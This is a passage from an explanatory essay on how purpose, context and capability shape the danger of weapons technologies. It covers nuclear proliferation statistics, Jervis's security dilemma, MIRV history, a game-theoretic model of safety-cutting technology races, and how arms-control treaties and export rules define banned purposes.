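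Waiting for more data has not helped much. In the coding Miller uses, which runs to 2009, the last country to start seeking the bomb was Syria, in 2000.

### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a country's nuclear power programme should change an estimate of whether it will build a bomb. An analyst starts with the odds that the country will build one, then multiplies them by the share of bomb-building countries that had a power programme beforehand, divided by the share of other countries that had one.

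Miller's data cover 6,198 country-years, and in 15 of them the country started a weapons programme the following year. The odds of a start are therefore 15 to 6,183, or about 1 to 412. Countries had a power reactor running or under construction before 4 of the 15 starts (27%) and in 776 of the other 6,183 country-years (13%). Such a reactor was thus about 2.1 times as common before a start, so the odds for a country that has one rise to 1 to 194, a chance of 0.51%.

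If she learns instead that a reactor is already running, her odds of a start fall. A reactor was already running before 1 of the 15 starts (7%) and in 591 of the other country-years (10%), so the odds are 1 to 591, a chance of 0.17%.

Either way, she should still put the chance that the country starts a weapons programme next year below 1%. At a constant 0.51% a year, though, about 14% of countries would start one within thirty years, compared with 6% at the 0.20% rate for countries without reactors. The share is similar in Miller's lists of countries, where thirty-three had an energy programme without having sought the bomb beforehand and five of them (15%) later sought it. The declared purpose was therefore a fairly reliable guide, but a one-in-seven chance is a serious danger when the weapon can destroy a city.

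An analyst who already knows a good deal about the country should revise her estimate less. Suppose she gives a rich, industrial state without reactors a 2% yearly chance. If it begins an energy programme, Miller's odds ratio of 1.4 would raise her estimate to only 2.8%. Most of the difference between 0.20% and 0.51% seems to come from other differences between countries that build reactors and those that don't.

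These calculations combine evidence from the reactor with the government's statement of its purpose. The statement alone should hardly move the estimate, because governments that want a bomb make it about as readily as governments that don't. Features that cost money to fake are more informative. Satellite pictures from the early 2000s showed that North Korea's reactors had no connection to power lines. France chose a reactor design that made it easier to produce plutonium for weapons without foreign supplies. An enrichment or reprocessing plant is hard to justify economically in a country with only a few power reactors, so a government that insists on one gives outsiders a reason to doubt its declared purpose.

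### Inspectors and suppliers

Miller agrees with Fuhrmann that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks it also makes a bomb politically harder to build, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. Foreign governments know that reactors can help a weapons programme, so they watch countries that have them. Most reactors also come with safeguards, the inspections and material accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons.

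To test whether this scrutiny makes a difference, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes in 15 countries. American analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15% of assessments when the country had an energy programme, and in 52% when it didn't. They overestimated it in 48% of assessments when there was an energy programme and in 15% when there wasn't. Reactors seem to have made the analysts more suspicious but hardly more accurate, since they were right in a little over a third of assessments with an energy programme and exactly a third without one. But suspicion, like accurate knowledge, can restrain a government. States seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of years when they had an energy programme and in 9% of years when they didn't.

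A state that wants a bomb may therefore do better without the cover of a peaceful programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought it would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead worked secretly on enriching uranium, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. Israel and North Korea also built their plutonium reactors in secret. Of the states that sought weapons from 1954 on, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

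Sanctions also hurt a country more when it depends on imported nuclear fuel and equipment. In 2017, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to demand safeguards on what they export. Taiwan, which had a weapons programme in the 1970s, relied on American uranium fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands about the nuclear programme because nuclear plants would soon provide half the island's electricity. The United States also threatened to withdraw military protection, so the fuel was only part of the reason Taiwan gave up its weapons programme.

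Sweden is a more striking case, because its energy programme was never purely peaceful. The planners of the late 1940s wanted electricity, with plutonium for weapons "as a side effect". But the reactors needed heavy water from the United States, which had supplied it for peaceful use and did not want a Swedish bomb. Swedish officials later found that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense, and these came with American inspections. Dependence on American supplies was one of several things that discouraged Sweden from building a bomb, and it never did. The supply contracts gave reason to doubt that it would, even though the secret plans pointed to a weapon.

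The same restraints did not stop four countries with energy programmes from building bombs. France faced no American sanctions because it tested its first bomb in 1960, before the United States adopted a stricter policy. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that produced uranium for weapons. It faced sanctions, but its leaders believed these would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other aims seemed more important.

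Treaty membership may matter too. CSIS describes a 2016 study in which Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared similar countries inside and outside the Nonproliferation Treaty. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. These figures include ongoing pursuit as well as new starts, so they aren't comparable with Miller's rates. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for states choosing whether to join, but they couldn't observe governments' secret intentions.

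A country that refrains from building a bomb can still be close to having one. Miller cites data on 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, 15 of which had energy programmes. He argues that such countries can't start a nuclear war, but this holds only while they remain without weapons. If a new rival appeared or an ally withdrew its protection, they could build a bomb faster than a country that had never had reactors. Inspectors and suppliers make a government less likely to try to build a bomb, but an energy programme makes it more likely to succeed if it does try, and that effect may last for decades after the inspectors and suppliers have lost their influence.

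Iran's energy programme attracted the kind of attention Miller describes. Iran has always said its uranium enrichment is peaceful, and in 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018. A task force report from Harvard's Belfer Center recounts how Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, as they had long threatened to do. Scrutiny of a programme declared peaceful can thus end in war, a harm that does not appear in counts of weapons programmes.

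Much of the restraint in Miller's account came from American exports, which have declined. Of the 60 reactors under construction in 2017, American companies had won export contracts for only four. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center, Miller warned that the United States was becoming less able to use nuclear trade to discourage countries from building weapons. Russia, which had become the dominant exporter, has long supplied fuel for the reactors it sells and taken back the spent fuel, so buyers have less need to enrich or reprocess. A Russian reactor may therefore be no more dangerous than an American one, if Russia keeps to that policy and is willing to cut off a customer that starts work on a bomb.

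## How do rivalry, budgets and industry shape what is built and used?

In Fuhrmann's nuclear data, states with a long-standing rival started weapons programmes at nearly ten times the rate of similar states without one. Fear of the rival is the obvious explanation, but contractors' need for new orders and armed services' desire to replace their existing weapons can also lead to new ones. Teams racing to finish first may skip precautions. These pressures can lead to harm that nobody involved wants, which is a good reason to judge a technology by its context.

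### Arming in self-defence

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) describes the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. A householder, by contrast, can put bars on her windows without endangering her neighbours. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald said that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis doesn't dispute this, but he argues that British policy made Japan less secure even if the British didn't want that.

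A defensive aim can even lead to an attack. In 1799 the French government wanted to keep what the Revolution had gained, but France's neighbours still faced war because the government believed that only an offensive would protect those gains.

Jervis thinks the dilemma is much worse in some circumstances than in others, partly because of the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This balance also affects arms races. Suppose a country spends $100 million on forces that could attack, and its rival can restore its own safety for $60 million. If the first country reacts at the same rate, it spends $36 million, and each reaction is smaller than the last until the two have spent a total of $250 million. If it costs $120 million to offset $100 million, each reaction is larger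 than the last, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or gives up.

An advantage for offence also makes it tempting to strike first in a crisis. A government that expects war may attack even if it would much rather have peace, because it could lose by waiting.

It also matters whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Forge denies that any weapon is defensive by nature, but Jervis needs only a difference of degree. He admits that some forces, including navies, are hard to classify even in this looser way. Combining the two conditions gives him four possible worlds:

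| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | There is a security dilemma, but peaceful states may still be able to feel safe together |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; arming for it gives a warning | Doubly stable |

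In the doubly dangerous world, a forecaster learns very little from knowing that a government wants only to defend itself. That government will buy the same weapons as a conqueror, and in a crisis it may use them first for the same reasons. When observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, a peaceful government can buy different weapons from an aggressor, so its purpose affects what it builds. On Jervis's theory, then, how well a forecaster can predict a government's behavior from its purpose depends partly on the context.

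Jervis's main example of the doubly dangerous world is Europe before 1914, though it doesn't quite fit, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Prussia had won quick, cheap wars under Bismarck, and most leaders expected the next war to be similar, so they spent heavily on arms, recruited allies in advance and planned to move first. Jervis thinks the doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if decision makers had understood the weapons they already had. Predicting the danger in 1910 would have required knowing what the generals believed as well as what their weapons could do.

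Jervis concedes that his theory can't easily explain why the same powers got through several earlier crises without a war. The 1930s are a different problem for the theory, because Germany's purpose mattered a great deal. Britain and France expected defence to dominate again and armed at a relaxed pace, which would have left everyone fairly secure if Germany had been content with its borders. But Germany was not content, and it put its effort into finding ways to break the stalemate.

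Francis Gavin writes in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis himself later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War, even though the Cold War looks like the best case for the theory. If Jervis was right, mutual fear only partly explains even the largest arms race in history. He had still identified a way two peaceful governments could make each other more dangerous.

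### The next contract

In his farewell address in January 1961, President Eisenhower warned Americans against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". He meant the large armed forces and arms industry that the country had acquired since the Second World War. By including "unsought" influence, he allowed for influence without a conspiracy. People whose careers depend on weapons may sincerely overestimate the threats those weapons are supposed to meet.

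Steven Rosen (1973), in *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex*, summarised a collection of studies and concluded that most of the theory held up, except for versions that alleged a deliberate plot. He found that new weapons tended to pass from development into production with little resistance, especially when a large factory stood idle. Other findings fit the theory less well. Members of Congress from districts that depended on defence spending were not significantly more hawkish than others, and stock prices suggested that investors expected profits to rise if the Vietnam War ended. If those investors were right, industry had more reason to want weapons built than used.

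The political scientist James Kurth proposed a more specific mechanism in testimony published in *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), by Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production. He charted the main military aircraft, missile and space contracts from 1960 to 1977 against the nine large American production lines that filled them. A line finishing one big contract usually began another within about a year, normally for a more advanced version of the same product. Boeing moved from the Minuteman missile to Minuteman III in 1968, and Lockheed moved from the Polaris submarine missile to Poseidon in the same year and later to Trident. Kurth called this the "follow-on imperative" and thought it could explain 15 of 17 major contracts.

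One objection is that a company that has built missiles will often make the best offer for the next one. Kurth replied that in at least three cases the government's own evaluators had preferred a different company on technical grounds, and higher officials had overruled them. The evaluators wanted Boeing to build the C-5A transport aircraft, for example, but the contract went to Lockheed. Jacques Gansler, a defence-industry specialist who testified on the same day, suggested that a company short of work puts its best people on the bid and cuts its price, so it may win without anybody trying to rescue it. But he agreed that there was inertia inside the armed services, where people who have had tanks will study another tank.

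The figure of 15 out of 17 is the share of contracts that Kurth could connect to a company's earlier work, and some of the connections are loose. It doesn't measure how often companies that finished one contract won another. Kurth also mostly listed companies that were still large in the 1970s, which leaves out those that shrank after failing to win a new contract. Republic Aviation, for instance, stopped making its F-105 fighter-bomber in the mid-1960s with no major aircraft to follow it, and was soon bought by another company.

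Kurth's testimony also contained a forecast, which is a better test. Production of Minuteman III was ending, and he expected Boeing to receive either the next land-based missile (the MX) or a cruise missile. Boeing won the air-launched cruise missile in 1980. Rockwell lost the B-1 bomber when President Carter cancelled it in 1977, and got it back under President Reagan in 1981. This is only modest support, because Kurth had named two possible missiles for Boeing.

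Institutions can also influence what a weapon can do. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that accuracy is not the natural result of technical progress. For example, according to *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of American missile policy, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked in 1969 for money to make the Poseidon missile significantly more accurate, but withdrew the request under pressure from the Senate. He tried again in the next budget, and Congress refused. By mid-1973 a new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had started further programmes to improve accuracy.

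### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and releases them one after another on different courses, so that each can hit a separate target. The United States put MIRVs on Minuteman III missiles in 1970 and on Poseidon missiles in 1971. The Soviet Union followed, putting them on land-based missiles in 1975 and on submarine missiles in 1978.

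Putting multiple warheads on each missile makes striking first more attractive. *The Origin of MIRV* cites an estimate that one fairly small, accurate warhead would have a 62% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. If two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, all in silos, an attacker that fires all of its missiles destroys about 620 and has none left, while the victim has 380. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can do the same damage with 333 missiles and keep 667. If it fires all 1,000, it can send three warheads to each silo and leave the victim with only about 55 missiles. This calculation leaves out submarines, bombers and missile failures, but it shows why either side might fear waiting. Jervis thought that if both superpowers came to rely on land-based missiles with MIRVs, they could recreate his doubly dangerous world.

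Officials often justified MIRVs as an answer to Soviet missile defences, since defences that can stop a few warheads may not be able to stop many. The concern was real enough that in the late 1960s American planners aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the country's land-based force, at Soviet missile-defence sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

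But MIRVs were originally meant to cover more targets, not to overcome missile defences. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than Minuteman missiles, and that splitting each missile's payload was a way to cover them. Laird said that the United States had funded work on MIRVs before it knew about the defences around Moscow. A classified history from February 1976, *MIRV*, lists the requirement for more warheads ahead of the requirement to penetrate defences. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* identifies the history's author as Daniel Buchonnet of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory.

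Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, supported MIRVs because he wanted to restrain other parts of the arms race, and so helped to produce one of its most dangerous weapons. He opposed the military's demand for an American missile defence, and MIRVs helped him argue that such defences were futile. He also opposed its demand for many more missiles, and putting several warheads on each missile let him cover more targets without buying more missiles.

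In 1969 Foster described MIRVs to another committee as a "hedge". He said the United States could negotiate about MIRVs if the Soviet Union turned out not to be trying to protect its cities. In *Why MIRV?*, Michael Krepon collects this and other justifications, and notes that they shifted over time and that some officials contradicted themselves.

In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which tested Foster's offer. The Department of Defense's official history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* records that each country could keep two sites with 100 interceptors each. An accompanying agreement capped the number of missiles, but neither document limited warheads or MIRVs. The physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the government on weapons, later said of MIRVs that when the threat from missile defences disappeared, "We did not really consider giving them up."

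The negotiators had discussed a ban on MIRVs, but each side proposed terms that suited itself. The American proposal would have forbidden deployment but let the United States, which was ahead in testing, keep producing and storing MIRVs. The Soviet proposal would have forbidden production and deployment but allowed the tests that Soviet engineers still needed. Opponents of a ban said nobody could verify it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), this was probably not the decisive objection, because the United States could have monitored a ban on flight tests without sending inspectors. It concludes that American officials mainly wanted freedom of action. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger also expected furious criticism at home if they gave up MIRVs.

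In 1974 a senator asked Schlesinger why the country needed MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defences. Schlesinger said it did not need them and would not deploy them in that case. He described the research as insurance in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. That is a reasonable argument for research, but the United States had begun deploying MIRVs four years earlier, and both the Air Force and the Navy were fielding them.

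Anyone who believed the public justification for MIRVs would have expected them to disappear, or at least stop spreading, after 1972. Military planners wanted MIRVs so they could hit more targets, and that purpose predicted what happened quite well. The case shows that a forecaster can choose the wrong purpose, particularly when officials have an audience to persuade, but it doesn't show that purpose is useless for forecasting.

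It is less clear how much industry contributed. Kurth had counted Minuteman III and Poseidon among his follow-on contracts, but in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (1984) he conceded that his idea did not easily explain the decision to build MIRVs and that strategic and bureaucratic explanations were more plausible. Boeing's need for work may help to explain why there was another Minuteman, but not why it had three warheads, since Boeing could presumably have earned money from a missile with one.

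Rivalry explains more of the decision to deploy MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted to give them up while the other might keep them, and both ended up worse off. Senator Henry Jackson pointed out in 1972 that Soviet missiles were more numerous and could lift far more weight, so they could eventually carry more warheads. He took this as a reason not to restrict the American programme, but it could equally have been a reason to ban MIRVs while the United States was ahead. The American lead in land-based MIRVs lasted five years, after which American silos faced the same danger as Soviet ones.

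### Winning by cutting corners

MIRVs worked as their designers wanted, but competition can also make accidents more likely, even when everyone involved wants a safe product. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They had advanced AI in mind, but they say the model applies to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever finishes first.

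In the model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

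A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster if *e* = 1. Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, don't know how capable either of them is. If both choose the same safety level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If both have chosen 0.8 and one goes down to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.8 to it, so it gains roughly 0.008. But its project also becomes 0.01 less safe, and because it would have won anyway in half of cases, it loses 0.005. The team therefore does better by cutting safety. The other team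 can reason in the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are each 0.005. Although neither team wants a disaster, the chance of one is then 50%.

The general formula for this case is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting different numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

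| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. So does a higher *μ*, because differences in skill then matter more and teams gain less by cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so, surprisingly, does knowledge of the teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and when all the teams know each other's skill, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues accept, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

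The figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not real-world estimates. Setting *e* to 1 is a strong assumption if the disaster would also kill the team, since few people would find a rival's success as bad as that. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, but an overconfident team could cause a disaster even without rivals.

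More recent models drop some of the simplifications. If teams get richer as they race, they eventually have so much to lose that they stop, though often later than would be best for everyone. Other models let a team divide its effort between capability and safety, and a leader can then discourage a follower by investing in either. A leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. This was already true in the 2013 model when capabilities are public, because the leader is completely safe once its lead is at least *e*. The later models mostly add that a team can build such a lead, or become rich enough to stop taking risks, during the race itself.

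All the teams in the 2013 model have the same good design purpose, so differences in purpose can't explain why some races end in disaster more often than others. Enmity, however, depends partly on what the teams or their sponsors want. The American argument in 1949 over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was similarly about how bad losing would be. As Jervis tells it, opponents thought that the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, and supporters thought that this would almost certainly be a catastrophe. A government that exaggerates how bad losing would be will take risks that its real situation doesn't require.

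### Where context stops mattering

No amount of rivalry could make the smallpox vaccine as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb. Context mostly changes how likely people are to build and use a technology, and a probability can't rise above 1. If a device can kill at most ten people, a single use can't cause more than ten expected deaths, even during a war. A bomb that could kill a million people causes ten expected deaths if the chance of it doing so is only one in 100,000.

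Physical capability limits the harm a weapon can do in a single use, but people may use it many times. An AK-47 can kill far fewer people at once than a hydrogen bomb, yet rifles of that design have killed far more, because governments ordered tens of millions of them and fought many wars with them. Comparing the total harm of different weapons therefore also requires knowing how many copies people will make, which depends heavily on who is paying.

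A weapon's capabilities also matter within a single rivalry. Jervis thought the superpowers would be safer if both relied on missiles in submarines. Each government could then build as many as it liked without threatening its rival's ability to retaliate, because submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and submarines are hard to find. *The Origin of MIRV* disputes the first reason, pointing out that Poseidon was nearly as accurate as the land-based Minuteman II and that planners assigned many submarine missiles to military targets. The second reason doesn't depend on accuracy, so two governments that distrusted each other just as much could still be in less danger if they hid their missiles at sea.

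Rivals have sometimes shown restraint, too. The 1972 treaty left MIRVs alone but restricted missile defences, although contractors and officers on both sides were eager to build them. The Air Force got only two prototypes of the B-70 bomber before the government cancelled it. In 2010 the United States decided to put a single warhead on each of its 450 Minuteman III missiles, though its submarines still carry missiles with several warheads each. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the official reason for the Minuteman decision, which was to reduce either side's incentive to strike first. Jervis had made much the same argument in 1978.

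These cases show that governments sometimes give up weapons despite rivalry, but not how often. Governments may mainly give up weapons they expected to be useless.

Those who think the danger depends on context can reply that a weapon's capability itself depends on what its sponsors wanted and could afford. Engineers could make the Poseidon missile more accurate only when politicians paid for it, and the hydrogen bomb existed because President Truman ordered a crash programme.

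Rivalry, budgets and industry do much to shape which weapons are built, but sponsors can only choose among things that are physically possible. The United States spent heavily on missile defence in the 1960s and 1970s without getting a shield that could protect its cities from a large Soviet attack, while a much smaller country can destroy a city once it has a few kilograms of plutonium and the skill to use it. Sponsors also sometimes build on existing work. The physicist Herbert York traced MIRVs to several separate lines of work, stressing the parallel development of a rocket stage that could release multiple satellites into different orbits. Nobody would have put warheads on such a device without a military sponsor, but much of the ability to do so would have existed anyway.

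A government can keep a capability it has paid for after the circumstances that justified it have gone. In 2010, nearly twenty years after the Soviet Union broke up, some American missiles in silos still carried three warheads each.

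## How do treaties and export rules treat purpose?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, bans biological weapons, and the ban depends on what a government wants its bacteria for. Satellites could not show that purpose, though they could count the missile interceptors that the two countries agreed to limit the next month. Other treaties and export rules rely on how a weapon works, what it can do, or who is buying it.

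| Basis of the rule | Where it appears | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes |
| Purpose | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Toxic chemicals, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" |
| Design | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness |
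| Design | Mine-ban treaty (1997) | Mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" |
| Capability | Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Rockets and drones "capable of delivering at least" 500 kg over 300 km |
| Recipient and circumstances | Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | No transfer if the exporting state "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the recipient would use the arms for genocide or certain other crimes |
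| Recipient and circumstances | EU dual-use regulation (2021) | Unlisted goods that "are or may be intended" for weapons of mass destruction, among other uses |

### Banning a purpose

The biological and chemical conventions both use the *general purpose criterion*, which bans agents according to the purpose people hold them for, not by a list. A list would have worked badly. Doctors inject botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, to treat muscle spasms. Chlorine purifies drinking water and is on none of the lists that the chemical convention uses to organise its inspections, but Syria still broke the convention when its helicopters dropped chlorine on towns.

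Which purpose a treaty forbids matters a good deal. OPCW Synthesis' *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001) describes a draft treaty, written by scholars at Harvard and Sussex, that would have made it an international crime for individuals to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The scholars wanted the test to be "hostile intent". They opposed a rival proposal to punish only the use of biological weapons with "lethal intent", because it would have legitimised weapons meant to make people ill without killing them. Their draft also covered anyone who "knowingly" gave substantial help, so a supplier could not escape liability by saying he never wanted his customer to make a weapon. Forge holds scientists responsible on similar grounds.

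The easiest way to evade a purpose rule is to claim a permitted purpose. In a 2021 introduction to the Biological Weapons Convention for the United Nations, the lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov points out that the treaty doesn't define "peaceful purposes" beyond giving some examples, and doesn't ban research on defences. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. American officials called the project defensive, but critics thought it broke the treaty's ban on making such devices.

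The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which killed more than 120 hostages. *The Limits of Dual Use* (Tara Mahfoud and colleagues, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2018) reports concerns that the same exemption could be used to permit other drugs that act on the brain. A scholar at the University of Bradford replied in the same magazine (*Limits of Dual Use*, 2018) that the convention's scientific advisers had long rejected the term "non-lethal" for such chemicals. The advisers could not change the rule, but in December 2021 the convention's members voted 85 to 10 that law enforcement does not cover the use of drugs that act on the brain as aerosols.

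### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention. According to Tuzmukhamedov, the Soviet and American delegations introduced identical drafts on the same day in August 1971. Within a couple of years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines but secretly developed weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and could have produced anthrax by the ton.

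The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

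A treaty that banned a list of germs would also have failed here, since any such list would have included anthrax. The lack of inspectors did more damage than the actual treaty's wording. But the wording made suspicions harder to confirm from a distance, because a country with a large vaccine industry has innocent reasons to own large fermentation tanks.

The words "in quantities" become useful when inspectors can check whether an amount fits its stated peaceful purpose, because they then don't need direct evidence of intent. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq, working outside the convention, found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used for growing bacteria. Iraq said they were for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost two centuries. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had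 run an offensive weapons programme.

### Does a purpose rule age well?

*The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, Nuclear Threat Initiative, November 2025) defends the purpose rule because the rule still applies when technology changes. The drafters of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention knew nothing of gene editing or of germs designed with AI. Such germs are still biological agents, so the convention covers them without amendment if someone makes them for hostile purposes.

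The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, whether or not they appear on its lists. When assassins used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the attack violated the convention, even though its members didn't add Novichoks to the lists until 2019. If the ban covered only listed chemicals, a chemist could evade it by inventing new ones.

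However, the scope of the biological convention isn't always clear. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Bijl and colleagues recount that Denmark and the Netherlands then said the treaty did not cover insects at all. They also accept that hostile intent is almost impossible to prove, and that negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001.

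Bijl and colleagues propose inferring intent from how a laboratory behaves. Assessors would grade each facility from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on its technical risk, its leadership's oversight, its negligence and its transparency, and could then average the grades. A bad average would justify an investigation without amounting to an accusation. But averaging could hide the worst cases. A secret weapons laboratory with excellent safety procedures might get 4 for technical risk and transparency, and 1 for oversight and negligence. An open but badly run hospital laboratory with harmless samples, no safety committee and no paperwork could get 1 for technical risk and transparency, and 4 for oversight and negligence. Both would average 2.5. Bijl and colleagues admit that combining safety with security can blur the line between carelessness and deliberate violation. Assessors could avoid some of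 this by looking at the worst grade as well as the average.

### Design and capability

Rules about a weapon's design work best when the hardware shows what it is for. An engineer can test, for example, whether a mine explodes under the weight of a person. Even so, a rule agreed in 1996 left a loophole. It covered only mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off, so a government could claim that its mine had another main use. The 1997 mine-ban treaty closed this loophole by dropping the word "primarily".

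Manufacturers still have some room for evasion. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, including those with a device that explodes if someone tries to move them. A maker can therefore label a mine "anti-vehicle" even if a person could set off its fuse by accident. Soldiers can also change how a mine is triggered once it is in the field. For example, the treaty allows a Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls, only if a soldier fires it by hand and not if someone connects it to a tripwire.

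The blinding-laser protocol covers weapons that have blinding as one of their combat functions, so a maker can't avoid it by adding a second function. But it permits blinding as a side effect of lasers used for another military purpose, such as measuring the distance to a target, and a powerful rangefinder can destroy an eye. A strong beam fails Miller's test for values in artefacts because more than one purpose could justify it.

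A change in circumstances can also lead states to abandon a rule based on a weapon's design. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine-ban treaty. Mines were no less dangerous to civilians than before, but these governments had become more afraid of facing a Russian attack without them.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries, sets thresholds for a missile's range (300 km) and payload (500 kg). Its founders chose 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much. Under its guidelines, governments should be especially strict about exporting rockets that meet both thresholds "regardless of their purpose", including rockets for launching satellites. The V-2, which could carry a ton about 320 km, would have met both thresholds as a weapon fired at London and as a research rocket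 carrying cosmic-ray detectors over New Mexico.

Sellers respond to thresholds by staying just under them. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile as carrying 480 kg for 280 kilometres, while its own army's version can fly about 500 kilometres. Thresholds also become outdated. The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime set its limits with missiles in mind, but large reconnaissance and attack drones later exceeded them too. In 2020 the United States decided to treat slower drones more leniently, partly because China, which isn't a member, was already selling them.

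### Looking at the buyer

The same rifle may be much more dangerous in one army's hands than in another's, and the Arms Trade Treaty requires exporting governments to take this into account. It forbids sales that they know would aid genocide or certain war crimes, and also requires them to refuse a sale if there is an "overriding risk" of serious violations.

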